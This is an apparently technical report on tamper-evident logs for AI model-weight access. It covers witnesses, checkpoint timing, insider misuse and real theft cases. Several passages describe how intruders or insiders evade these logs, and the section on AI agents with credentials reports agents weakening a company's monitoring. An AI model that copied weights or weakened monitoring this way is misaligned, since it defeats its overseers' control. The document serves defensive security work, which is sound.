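MAC is the function that computes the code, and H is a hash function, which nobody can feasibly run backwards. An intruder who takes over the machine on Monday evening, after entry 4, finds only K5. From K5 they can compute K6 and every later key, but not K3, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered entry 3. Bellare and Yee called this protection of entries written before a break-in forward integrity. Someone who keeps a copy of K1 in a safe place can recompute all the keys and check every entry.

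The intruder can still cut entries off the end. If entries 3 and 4 disappear, the codes on entries 1 and 2 remain valid, and the log looks as if the machine stopped working on Monday afternoon. The scheme also fails if an old key remains in a backup. Whoever holds K1 can forge any entry, so the scheme can't convince a regulator if the developer keeps K1.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured a similar weakness at the end of a log. They built a recorder for AI agents' actions and tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. When they also grouped every 100 entries under a Merkle tree, their checks caught the tampering at all ten. That result holds only if the intruder can't also replace the tree's root.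 They could detect a second, forked history only by comparing it with roots they had published on a public blockchain, which served as the witness.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach proposed tree-based logs of the kind described earlier, which allow such outside comparisons with far less data. With a chain, checking a new hash against an old one requires a hash for every entry in between. For a million entries at 32 bytes each, that is 32 megabytes, while a consistency proof from a tree stays under a kilobyte. These proofs are small enough for a developer to have its log checked every minute.

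A witness keeps a copy of the log's fingerprint where an intruder on the developer's machines can't reach it. Keys kept on those machines can't provide this protection, however they are arranged. To change a cosigned entry unnoticed, the intruder has to break into the witness too. Deleting entries from the end of the log would also be noticed, because the witness has a record of how many there were.

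### What fits between two checkpoints

The protection begins only when the witness signs. An intruder can change any entry added to the log between the last outside commitment and the break-in, a period Bindschaedler and colleagues call the compromise window.

Suppose the weights of model M take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The storage service writes an entry when the copy starts, after every 200 gigabytes, and when it ends. An intruder starts copying at 02:05:10. The table shows how long each entry can still be changed if checkpoints are made on the hour or on the minute and witnesses sign immediately.

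| Entry | Written at | Open with hourly checkpoints | Open with one-minute checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy starts | 02:05:10 | 54 min 50 s | 50 s |
| 200 GB sent | 02:07:50 | 52 min 10 s | 10 s |
| 400 GB sent | 02:10:30 | 49 min 30 s | 30 s |
| 600 GB sent | 02:13:10 | 46 min 50 s | 50 s |
| 800 GB sent | 02:15:50 | 44 min 10 s | 10 s |
| Copy ends | 02:18:30 | 41 min 30 s | 30 s |

With hourly checkpoints, the whole theft falls between the 02:00 and 03:00 checkpoints. Once the copy ends, the intruder has more than 41 minutes to delete all six entries. The witnesses will still sign the 03:00 checkpoint, because nothing they signed before has changed. With one-minute checkpoints, the witnesses have signed 13 times by the time the copy ends, and the intruder can no longer delete the first five entries undetected. The intruder has 30 seconds left to delete the last one.

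A thief who started copying at a random moment would finish within the same hourly interval 78% of the time, and one who knew the schedule could do so every time. At this speed the copy takes 800 seconds, so it can't fit within a shorter interval.

Faster connections shorten the theft. At 100 gigabits per second the copy takes 80 seconds, still longer than a minute. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers, each of which leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. For model M each share would be 100 megabytes, which takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 10 gigabits per second. No practical checkpoint interval is that short. A developer can also slow the theft by capping the storage system's outgoing connection. With a cap of one gigabit per second, the copy takes more than two hours, so even hourly checkpoints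 will interrupt it.

One-minute checkpoints protect well against an intruder who edits the log after the theft, but less well against one who already controls the log server during the theft and can delete each entry before the next checkpoint. To make this harder, the storage service can number and sign its entries before it sends them to the log. If it numbered the six entries 7301 to 7306, and the log jumps from 7300 to 7307, any reader will see that six are missing. To hide the theft, the intruder would then need to control the storage service as well as the log server.

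The schedule for committing the log should depend on elapsed time rather than the number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues committed their log after a fixed number of events, and modeled one event per second. Batches of 10 left a window of ten seconds, and batches of 1,000 about 17 minutes. The estimated cost on a low-cost blockchain was $22.95 per 100,000 events for batches of 10 and $0.23 for batches of 1,000. A weight-access log may record events far less often. At four entries a day, as in the log of Monday's accesses, a batch of 100 would take 25 days to fill.

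### Recording an access before allowing it

An intruder can still remove an entry during the interval, however short it is. The developer can eliminate that interval by refusing to release the weights until the witnesses have signed for the request.

Sigsum, the log for software checksums, depends on a check of this kind. Its designers plan for an attacker who has a software publisher's signing key and controls the publisher's distribution servers, the log server, and some but not all of the witnesses. Such an attacker can sign a malicious update but can't use it in secret, because users' computers reject any update that comes without proof that its signature is in a cosigned log. The attacker therefore has to enter the signature in the log, where the publisher can find it.

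Stolen weights run on the thief's computers whether or not an entry exists, so the developer has to put the check at the point of release. When the deployment program requests the decryption key for model M, the key service first writes an entry and sends it to the log. The log issues a checkpoint that covers the entry, and the witnesses cosign it. The key service releases the key only after verifying the proof. By the time an intruder gets the key this way, the log holds a record of the request that the intruder can't remove without detection.

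Requiring cosignatures in advance means nobody can load a model while the witnesses are unreachable. Sigsum has the same dependence, since a publisher can't finish signing a release if the log is down. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let agents keep working when the blockchain is unavailable, which lengthens the compromise window. A developer serving customers could require cosignatures in advance only for copying the full weights to a new location.

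*Verifying LLM Inference* proposes a related check at loading. It uses two Merkle trees: an "inference ledger" with one leaf for each recorded exchange with a user, and a "model ledger" with one leaf for each saved version of a model. Whenever a server loads a model or a record into memory, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. A trusted logging device would hold the signing key. Other systems would keep the hashes they come across and later check that these are still in the ledgers, so an intruder would have to compromise many systems at once. This resembles using the developer's own machines as witnesses.

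The model ledger can reveal that someone has swapped or altered the weights, but unlike a weight-access log, it can't reveal that someone has read them. The paper also assumes a secure log that captures every message leaving the inference server, which is what a developer would most like to prove. It acknowledges that an attacker could evade the checks if some messages never reached the log, or if the log stored a harmless version of what was sent.

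### Choosing the witness and the entries

A 2020 break-in at the certificate company DigiCert suggests how separate a witness has to be. On May 2, an intruder used a flaw in server-management software to enter the machines behind CT2, one of DigiCert's certificate logs. Rowley (2020), reporting for the company in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the intruder could have asked the management server for the log's signing key. Rowley doubted this had happened, because the intruder was openly running other programs and seemed unaware of the key. DigiCert had no proof either way, so it assumed the intruder had the key, made the log read-only and told browser makers to stop relying on it. Its other logs ran on separate infrastructure and were unaffected.

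The break-in came through a tool that managed several servers at once. If a developer and its witness shared such a tool, a cloud account or a login system, one intrusion could compromise both. The witness therefore needs its own machines, administrators and credentials. An auditor, a business partner or another AI company could serve as the witness, even one that trusts the developer or depends on it for income, because neither the witness nor the developer gains from helping the thief.

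A developer worried only about intruders may not need an outside witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and if nobody in the main network can administer that storage, it provides much of the protection a witness would. In practice, though, a company's own administrators tend to accumulate access to everything, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts gains the same access. An outside witness makes it easier to keep control of the log separate. The developer does not need a blockchain, which Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend mainly for parties that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust.

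One honest witness is enough for this purpose, though two or three would keep the scheme running when one goes offline. The developer's security team should fetch the latest cosigned checkpoint directly from a witness, because an intruder on the log server could give the team an old checkpoint and a shorter log that matches it.

The entries can be short. An investigator looking for an outsider needs to know which file or key was released, when, how much of it, to which machine and on whose credentials. The purpose of the access and the name of an approver matter much more when investigating insiders. But the service that releases the file or key must write the entry automatically, because an intruder could leave out anything that a person fills in afterwards or that the receiving machine reports about itself.

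The service should also write an entry at regular intervals when nothing has happened. Otherwise a quiet night looks the same as one when someone disconnected the logging. If the service writes one such entry a minute, three minutes without an entry is a fault that somebody has to explain. At 512 bytes per entry, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a year of these entries takes up about 270 megabytes per service.

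An intruder who can't rewrite the log may stop it instead, so the witness needs to raise the alarm when no checkpoint arrives, which the standard protocol does not require. The witness should telephone a named person, since the intruder may be reading the developer's email. Someone has to be available to answer at night, because 79% of data thefts in the Sophos cases took place outside the victim's business hours.

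### A failed check without an attack

In June 2021 a certificate log called Yeti 2022 failed in a way that looked like tampering. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how a monitoring program downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that differed from the one the log had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The log's operator then reported that a single bit had changed before the log signed its root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

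Ayer tested this explanation by flipping one bit at a time in the correct hash of the entry and looking for each result in the tree, and found one of them there. If an intruder replaces an entry with another, the new hash has no relation to the old one, and about half of its 256 bits will differ. Nobody can feasibly write a false entry whose hash differs from the original's by one bit, so a match of this kind points strongly to a fault rather than tampering.

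Witnesses that checked only consistency proofs would have missed the error, because the log had built its tree on the wrong hash and then kept extending that tree correctly. The error showed only when someone with the entries recomputed their hashes. Before publishing each checkpoint, a developer should have a second machine recompute the hashes from the entries.

The operator could not repair Yeti 2022 because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, and it would have had to find an entry that produced that hash. Browser makers stopped relying on the log. A developer could tolerate a similar error in its own log, though, if a copy of the entry held elsewhere confirmed the original wording.

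Faults seem to be much more common than attacks. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of certificate logs from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal. A security compromise caused one and cosmic rays caused two. Most came from the way the logs' software stored or merged new entries. The share of attacks could be higher for weight-access logs, because certificate logs hold public data that an intruder has less reason to erase. Even so, a developer that treats every failed check as a theft will probably exhaust its staff investigating software bugs.

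O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior" by a log, and that its rules allow for this. Chrome requires certificates to carry promises from more than one log, so they remained usable after the loss of DigiCert's CT2 log. Unlike a browser maker, a developer whose weights may have been stolen has to find out what caused the log's misbehavior.

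### Investigating a mismatch

Because the developer is not the suspect, it can lead the investigation and show the witness, the cloud host and the key custodian whatever they need to see. All four should coordinate over phones and accounts that don't use the developer's network. Before anyone repairs the log server, the investigators should copy its disks and memory, and the witness should save the requests it refused.

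Until investigators can rule out a break-in, they should assume that an intruder has every credential reachable from the affected machines. DigiCert made this assumption with CT2. For a developer, these credentials include the log's signing key, the storage service's key, the administrators' passwords and the keys that decrypt the weights. A stolen log key does less harm when checkpoints need cosignatures. New decryption keys protect the remaining copies of the weights, but not a copy the thief has already decrypted.

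DigiCert also had to decide how much of CT2 to trust. It set the cutoff at the last signed tree head (the term certificate logs use for a checkpoint) that it knew to be good, from 17:00 on May 2, about two hours before the estimated time of the break-in. A developer can use the same kind of cutoff, the last cosigned checkpoint from before the intruder arrived, if it can work out when that was. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. The log may therefore contain two weeks of entries that a compromised machine may have falsified when it wrote them, even if nobody has altered them since the witnesses signed.

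The witness can't restore lost entries because it holds only their fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their design, since a commitment without the stored contents proves only that a log existed. So the developer needs a full copy of the entries outside its network, encrypted if the keeper should not read it. Investigators can rebuild the tree from this copy and compare its root with the cosigned one. If the roots match, the copy shows the log as it stood at that checkpoint, even if the intruder changed the original. Investigators can then compare the entries after the trusted checkpoint with the key custodian's records and the host's traffic counts, where an extra terabyte leaving the network should stand out.

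Talos recommends that companies keep central logs for at least 90 days, which is short for model weights. Mandiant reports that an Iranian espionage group sometimes kept its access to organizations for two years or more. A weight-access log is small enough to keep for as long as the model has value. After the investigation, the developer can start a new log on clean machines, with the old log's last trusted checkpoint as its first entry.

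All this will usually come too late to stop the copying. In the Sophos cases, data left the network less than two hours before the defenders detected the attack. An intact log still helps the developer find out what was copied, and therefore whom it must warn and what a thief could now do.

### What an intruder can still hide

Witnesses and numbered entries protect a true record once it is written, but an intruder may arrive early enough to keep it from being written. Bindschaedler and colleagues, following Schneier and Kelsey, treat entries written before the machine is taken over as safe and offer no guarantee for later ones. An intruder who controls the storage service can copy the weights while the service issues a correctly numbered, validly signed report every minute that nothing has happened. A company could deliberately leave out accesses in the same way.

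Intruders often have time to find the machine that writes the log entries. Sophos found that data theft began about 79 hours after the start of an attack. The developer can make tampering harder by having the key service and the storage service each write their own entries on separate systems, so that a thief has to keep both from recording the theft. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the logging software on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They leave this to future work and note that a stolen hardware key or an unmonitored route out would still defeat the protection.

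Other intruders do not need to edit the log. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to some abuse of identity, such as guessed passwords, phishing or stolen login tokens. Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials is lower, at 9%, partly because it counts phishing separately. It found that software flaws were the most common way in, at 32%. If a thief logs in as engineer 207 and copies the weights, the service writes a correct entry under engineer 207's name, and only someone who reads the entries has a chance of noticing.

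## Insiders whose access is permitted

If engineer 207, rather than a thief with a stolen login, made Tuesday's copy, the log may be complete, unaltered and true but still contain no sign of wrongdoing, because the engineer has permission to copy model M to the research server. The copy is improper because of the engineer's reason for making it, such as a promise to a foreign buyer, or because of what the engineer does afterwards, such as running the model at night for a friend's company.

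### Readers instead of witnesses

A witness can't expose insiders who misuse permitted access, because the hashes it checks are equally valid for an honest copy and a dishonest one. Adding more witnesses makes no difference, since they would all run the same check.

The developer needs people to read the log. One of them can be a second approver, a colleague who must agree before the key service releases the weights. Only the approver can block a copy before it is made. But people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them, and a friend or junior colleague of the requester may find it hard to refuse. The key service, not the requester, should therefore choose the approver from a group who know the project.

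The person responsible for a model knows which experiments are using it. They could review the week's copies and ask about any that fit no experiment, much as the owner of a web address looks for certificates nobody requested. But someone who watches only one model won't notice an engineer who copies a small part of each of several models.

A security team that reads the entries for every model can notice this. It usually knows too little about the research to tell whether an experiment needs the full weights, so it has to ask someone who knows the work. The team also has to be outside the reporting line of the people it watches. If it reports to the head of research, its members may hesitate to question a copy their boss made. The developer should decide in advance who reads the entries about the chief executive and the head of security. A board member or an outside auditor could read them.

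Witnesses still help readers in one respect, because their dated signatures can show that the engineer stated a purpose and obtained approval before copying the weights, not after someone asked about it.

### What each entry must contain

Each entry in the four-entry log had only a time, a name and an event, which is too little for a reader to judge. The table expands the entry for Tuesday's copy with invented details.

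| Field | Tuesday's copy | Misuse it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Person or agent | Engineer 207 | Someone who doesn't work on the project copies the weights |
| Model version | Model M, with a hash of the weights file | Someone uses an approval for an old model to copy the newest one |
| Approval and approver | Approval 118, from engineer 52 | There was no approval, or two people always approve each other's requests |
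| Stated purpose | Measure M's error rate on chemistry questions for project 88 | The project has ended or doesn't need the weights |
| Bytes moved | 1 terabyte, the whole file | Someone with permission to inspect a small part takes everything |
| Destination | Research server 40 | The weights go to a laptop, a personal account or another project's server |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 | A copy stays on the server after the work is over |

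The storage service should fill in the version, the bytes and the destination, because the engineer may have a reason to misreport them. The engineer states the purpose, and the approver signs the approval.

A purpose such as "research" is useless because nobody could show it to be false. The purpose in the table implies a result that a reader can look for. If project 88 has no error rates for M by Friday, the model's owner can ask why. An insider can still run the approved experiment as cover, but has to do the work and file the results.

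The number of bytes read matters most when added up over time. Suppose engineer 207 may read up to 10 gigabytes of M a day to look for faults. After 100 days, the engineer could have all of M, which is one terabyte, without ever exceeding the limit. The developer can catch this by keeping a running total for each person and model version. The total should count only parts of the file that the person has not read before, because someone looking for a fault will often reread the same part, which a thief has no reason to do.

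The destination field records only one transfer. If engineer 207 later copies the weights from server 40 to a portable disk, a reader will learn of it only if server 40 also reports to the log. So every machine that may receive weights has to write its own entries, and the storage service should refuse to send weights to any machine that doesn't.

An expiry time lets a program do some of the checking. If the log has no deletion entry for server 40 by 18:00 on Friday, the program can raise the alarm regardless of anyone's motives. But a deletion entry proves only that the service removed that one file, and the engineer may have made another copy first.

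Even a log with every field filled in correctly would not reveal an engineer who runs the model at night for a friend's company, because the weights are already in the server's memory and the extra use involves no new access. To detect this use, the developer would need the server's own records of which programs ran and how much data left the machine.

### The log's administrator

The log's administrator is an insider who can also edit it. Witnesses help expose such edits, because changing a cosigned entry makes the log fail its next consistency check. But the administrator can still keep new events out of the log by altering the settings that decide which events it records.

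For example, the administrator might exclude server 12 from the log, with a note that its routine entries were taking up too much space. No existing entry changes, so the witnesses keep signing, and from then on anyone can copy weights from server 12 without leaving an entry. To prevent this, the developer should require a log entry and approval from outside the administrator's team for each change of settings. A reader can also compare the company's registry of machines that hold weights with the list of machines that sent entries in the past hour. Server 12 would be in the registry but missing from the list.

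Insiders can also use planned maintenance to copy weights without leaving a record. An outsider who disconnects the log at 02:00 sets off an alarm, but an administrator can announce half an hour of maintenance a week ahead, and everyone will expect the log to stop. At 10 gigabits per second, half an hour is more than enough to copy model M. The storage service should therefore refuse to release weights whenever it can't reach the log, even during planned maintenance.

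An administrator can also turn off alerts, shorten the time the company keeps entries, or look up what the log's readers have been searching for. The best protection is to ensure that nobody who can open the weights can also run or change the log, so that an insider needs an accomplice. A witness that refuses to sign should contact someone other than the administrator, because the administrator might explain the problem away.

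### Ding, Li and the listening device at OpenAI

Three recent cases involving employees of leading AI companies give some idea of how insiders take things and how companies find out, though none is known to involve weights.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Over the same period he discussed a senior post at one Chinese technology company and began founding another.

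The March 2024 indictment describes how Google discovered the thefts. In early December 2023 Google noticed a later upload and questioned Ding, who said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Late that month Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. It then searched his past network activity and found records of the earlier uploads, the oldest from about 19 months before.

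A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

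A weight-access log would not have recorded what Ding took, because he took documents rather than weights. A similar log for documents might have helped if it recorded destinations and kept running totals. He took about six pages a day on average, which would hardly stand out on any one day. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into new files before uploading them. A log that followed only the original files would have shown him reading them, which was part of his job. The court's decision also suggests that such records have limits as evidence, since they helped prove that he took the files but not that he meant to help a government.

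xAI's case against Xuechen Li is a civil suit, and what follows is the company's account. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarizes the complaint, which xAI filed on August 28, 2025. Li was one of the company's first engineers and helped train its model Grok. On July 25 he allegedly copied trade secrets to his own devices, on the same day that he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI. The suit does not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ever worked there.

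xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, in a routine review of logs from its security software, and that Li admitted it in writing a few days later with his lawyer present. So someone did read the logs, but 17 days after the copying and two weeks after the resignation. Bloomberg Government describes the material as secrets about Grok and does not mention weights. If Li had copied weights from logged storage, the destination field would have contained a personal device, and a program could have blocked the transfer or raised an alarm on July 25. For other files, a weight-access log would have been no use.

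No court has yet decided the OpenAI criminal case. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found it on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested him on October 9. He faces one count under the Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison.

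Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November and is due to stand trial in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). On November 24, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing was set for December 3.

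A weight-access log would have shown nothing in this case either. The charge is about conversations in a room that Alfozan had no authority to use, and OpenAI says that even its main code repository does not contain the weights. The alleged preparation looks more like misuse of permitted access. According to the affidavit described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), Alfozan asked an AI agent for OpenAI staff which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners, about six weeks before the recorder was placed. An employee planning a meeting might ask the same questions, which look suspicious now because someone found a recorder.

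These are cases that companies detected and made public, so they can't show how often insiders take things or how many succeed. They do suggest that insiders often want documents, plans and conversations, which are smaller than weights and less well guarded. The broader an insider's permissions, the less misbehavior any log can expose. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Reading that material breaks no access rule, so someone checking the log would find no mismatch. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

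### AI agents with credentials

Developers now give AI agents the passwords and keys they need to run experiments, move files and repair servers. An agent that can copy weights is an insider. If it misuses that access, the cause may be its own mistaken reasoning, the person who instructed it, or a stranger who planted instructions in something it read, and the log entry can look the same in each case.

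A log entry for an agent needs more detail about identity. A hundred copies of one agent may work at the same time under one account, so "coding agent" isn't enough to identify which one copied the weights. The entry should identify the particular run, the version of the model behind the agent, and the person who started it. If engineer 207 asks an agent to arrange an experiment, and that agent starts a second agent that copies the weights, the entry should list the engineer and both agents. Otherwise, engineers could use agents to keep their own names out of the log.

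When an agent requests access, the service should fill in the purpose field from the task that a person assigned. An explanation the agent writes at the moment of access is weak evidence, because agents can easily write plausible ones. The service can also issue a key for that task alone, which works for one model version and one destination and expires after an hour.

Readers can investigate an agent more fully than a person, because the developer can save everything the agent read, wrote and did during the run. They can go through that record to find out what led to the copy. The agent's written reasoning may not reliably explain why it acted, but the record also includes the actual instructions it received and the commands it ran. The developer can also stop an agent immediately without treating anyone unfairly.

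Agents may administer the log too, since maintaining software is one of their main uses. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's monitoring. A developer should therefore prevent agents that can reach the weights from changing the log's settings, as it would with human staff. It should also be careful about using an agent as the only reader of other agents' entries, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes.

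### Rare theft and frequent false alarms

A frontier developer may record far more accesses than people can read, so software has to choose which ones a person sees. Suppose the log gains 20,000 entries a day, or 7.3 million a year, and one entry a year is malicious. Suppose also that a program flags unusual entries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

```
false alarms a day     20,000 × 0.001      =    20
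false alarms a year    7,300,000 × 0.001   = 7,300
```

Even if the program is certain to flag the malicious access, only one alarm in 7,301 is real. At half an hour each, checking the alarms would take about 3,650 hours a year, roughly the full-time work of two people. They would see a real alarm only about once a year, and might dismiss it along with the thousands of false ones.

Matching entries to approvals improves these odds, because a program can do the comparison exactly. It checks that the person, version, destination and number of bytes in each entry match an approval that is still valid. If clerical mistakes cause a mismatch once in 100,000 entries, there will be 73 false alarms a year. If the thief had no valid approval, one alarm in 74 is real, and a reader has time to investigate each one properly.

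An insider with a valid approval passes this check. The developer might catch that person by limiting the program that flags unusual behavior to fewer entries. Most accesses probably come from deployment software that loads known models onto known servers, and matching handles these well. If only 100 accesses a day come from people and from agents on open-ended tasks, the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 37 false alarms a year.

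| What sets off an alarm | Entries checked each year | False alarms each year | Share of alarms that are real, if the method catches the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behavior, all accesses | 7,300,000 | 7,300 | 1 in 7,301 |
| No matching approval | 7,300,000 | 73 | 1 in 74 |
| Unusual behavior, people and open-ended agents only | 36,500 | about 37 | about 1 in 38 |

Using both of the last two methods gives about 110 false alarms a year, or two a week.

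The result depends heavily on the quality of the approvals. If one entry in a thousand has a clerical mismatch, the false alarms return to 7,300. But an overly broad approval, such as one that lets a whole team copy any model to any server for a year, will match almost everything, including the theft. When the key service checks the approval before it releases the weights, most mistakes lead to refused requests that the person can correct within minutes, so the readers never have to see them.

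### Published entries that nobody read

Fina CA, a Croatian certification authority, issued certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses the address for a public service that helps computers find websites. A misused certificate could have let someone impersonate that service to users whose software trusted Fina. Cloudflare counted twelve certificates, the earliest from February 2024. Anyone could find them in public logs, but the first went unnoticed for about a year and a half, until September 2025. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

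Cloudflare was about as well placed to spot a bad certificate as a log reader can be. It ran the service at that address, understood certificate logs and sold a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. By its own account, its system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses like this one. It also received too many alerts about its other addresses to review by hand, so it had not turned alerts on everywhere. In 2015, Google noticed Thawte's unrequested certificates within three days.

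An AI developer could have a fully witnessed log with the same weakness, and it can find out by testing the people who read the log. For example, the security chief could register a file of random numbers as a secret model, have a trusted employee copy it to the wrong project's server, and time how long someone takes to ask about it. A few tests a year would also let the company estimate how many real thefts its readers would miss, which the illustrative figures above leave out.

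### When a reader finds something wrong

If the model's owner notices that project 88 produced no results and that server 40 still holds the copy of M on Saturday, the owner shouldn't start by asking engineer 207 for an explanation. Asking would warn the engineer, who could destroy evidence if guilty and wouldn't be harmed by a short delay if innocent.

xAI's complaint gives an example. The company says that on August 11, the day it discovered the copying, it demanded that Li return and destroy the data. On the same day, it says, Li changed the password of an important account that held downloaded secrets, so his later permission to search that account was worthless. A demand to destroy data also carries a risk of its own, since the suspect can use it as a reason to delete the evidence.

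In the listening-device case, the investigators waited. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card and worked with the FBI, and by October 5 a camera was in the room. Gioino reports that it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television that afternoon. Security staff also took a second recording board from a bag he had left in a printer room, and its removal could have alerted him. He was arrested three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

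Waiting is more dangerous when weights are at stake, because a suspect may finish copying them while investigators watch. The developer should first stop any transfer that could take weights out of its control, even if that warns the suspect. To make this less noticeable, the storage service can lower the speed limit on all outgoing connections, or the developer can let the approval expire on Friday as planned.

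Only a few people should know about the investigation at first, perhaps the head of security, a lawyer, one investigator and the reader who raised the question. Engineer 52, who approved the copy, should not know until the investigators have ruled out collusion. The log's administrator shouldn't know either, and the investigators should search a separate copy of the log so that nobody can see which entries interest them. They should save the entries with their cosigned checkpoints, the approval records, the records of server 40 and the transcripts of any agents involved.

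The engineer is then entitled to a fair hearing. In the illustrative figures, most alarms point to innocent people even with the better methods. The project may have ended early, an agent may have made the copy under the engineer's name, or a thief may have stolen the engineer's login. The engineer should be allowed to see the entries, take time to answer and bring an adviser. Someone who did not run the investigation should make the decision. The witnesses' signatures protect the engineer, whose lawyer can use them to check that the company has not rewritten the entries since the dispute began.

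The developer should also accuse the engineer only of what the evidence supports. Ding's judge upheld the theft convictions but found too little evidence of intent to help China. The judge in the OpenAI case said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," when he allowed Alfozan's release. Prosecutors disagree, and their motion alleges that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). A company that calls an employee a spy because of one odd log entry may ruin an innocent person's career, and its other staff may stop reporting their own mistakes.

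### The objection that this is staff surveillance

A weight-access log records what named employees do, when they do it and why. Managers could use it to find out who works late, who is slow or who has been talking to a regulator. Staff who expect this will resent the log and look for ways around it, such as keeping an unregistered copy of the weights for convenience, which would make the weights less safe.

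The log is narrower than most workplace monitoring because it covers only access to model weights, not messages, keystrokes or web browsing. Much of the evidence against Alfozan came from more intrusive sources, including his questions to an AI agent and office camera footage of him near the room on ten days in September. Few employees at a developer need access to the weights, and those who do can know about the log before they accept it.

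The developer can also identify people in the log by a number, such as 207, and keep their names in a separate table that readers may open only for a specific alarm. Because changing an entry would break the hash tree, the separate table also lets the developer remove a former employee's name without altering the log. The developer can forbid using the log to judge performance or look for whistleblowers, and can record every search so that staff representatives can check whether managers follow the rules. Employees should be able to see their own entries.

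These limits don't fully answer the objection. A log that covers only weights would have caught none of the conduct prosecutors alleged against Ding or Alfozan, and after the next such case a developer will feel pressure to log documents, chats and meetings in the same way. The argument for logging those closely is much weaker. A set of weights is a single file that gives whoever copies it the whole model, and few people need to open it. Nearly everyone at the company uses documents and chats all day, so logging them in the same detail would expose far more of people's working lives and produce many more false alarms.

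## A developer that misstates its own custody record

After the FBI arrested the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, the company said it had "no indications" that he had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Nothing suggests that this was untrue, but people outside OpenAI had to take it on trust, as they do with most of what a developer tells them about its weights.

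The statement describes what OpenAI knew in mid-October, so it would be false only if the company already had such an indication. An outsider could test a firmer claim, such as "no account or AI agent run belonging to this engineer has read any part of a weights file since he joined in July 2025". That would take a log of every access over those 15 months, with each agent run traced to the person who started it. The log would need cosignatures from before September 30, 2026, when staff found the recorder, because from that day any company would have had a reason to want a clean record. The outsider would also need a record of the same accesses kept by someone else, since otherwise they would have only OpenAI's own account.

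A developer under suspicion runs the log, holds its signing key and controls the machines that write the entries. The protections against intruders and insiders all depend on the developer wanting them to work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI models, counts company executives among the possible culprits and cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Volkswagen's cars carried software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. The laboratory records were accurate, so checking them more carefully would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with their own measuring equipment.

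### Five ways to misstate the record

Suppose a company's leadership secretly gives a business partner a copy of model M and tells a regulator that no outsider has one. The company could make its log match that claim in five ways.

| Method | What the company does | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an old entry | Logs the transfer in March and changes the destination to server 12 in May | The next consistency check |
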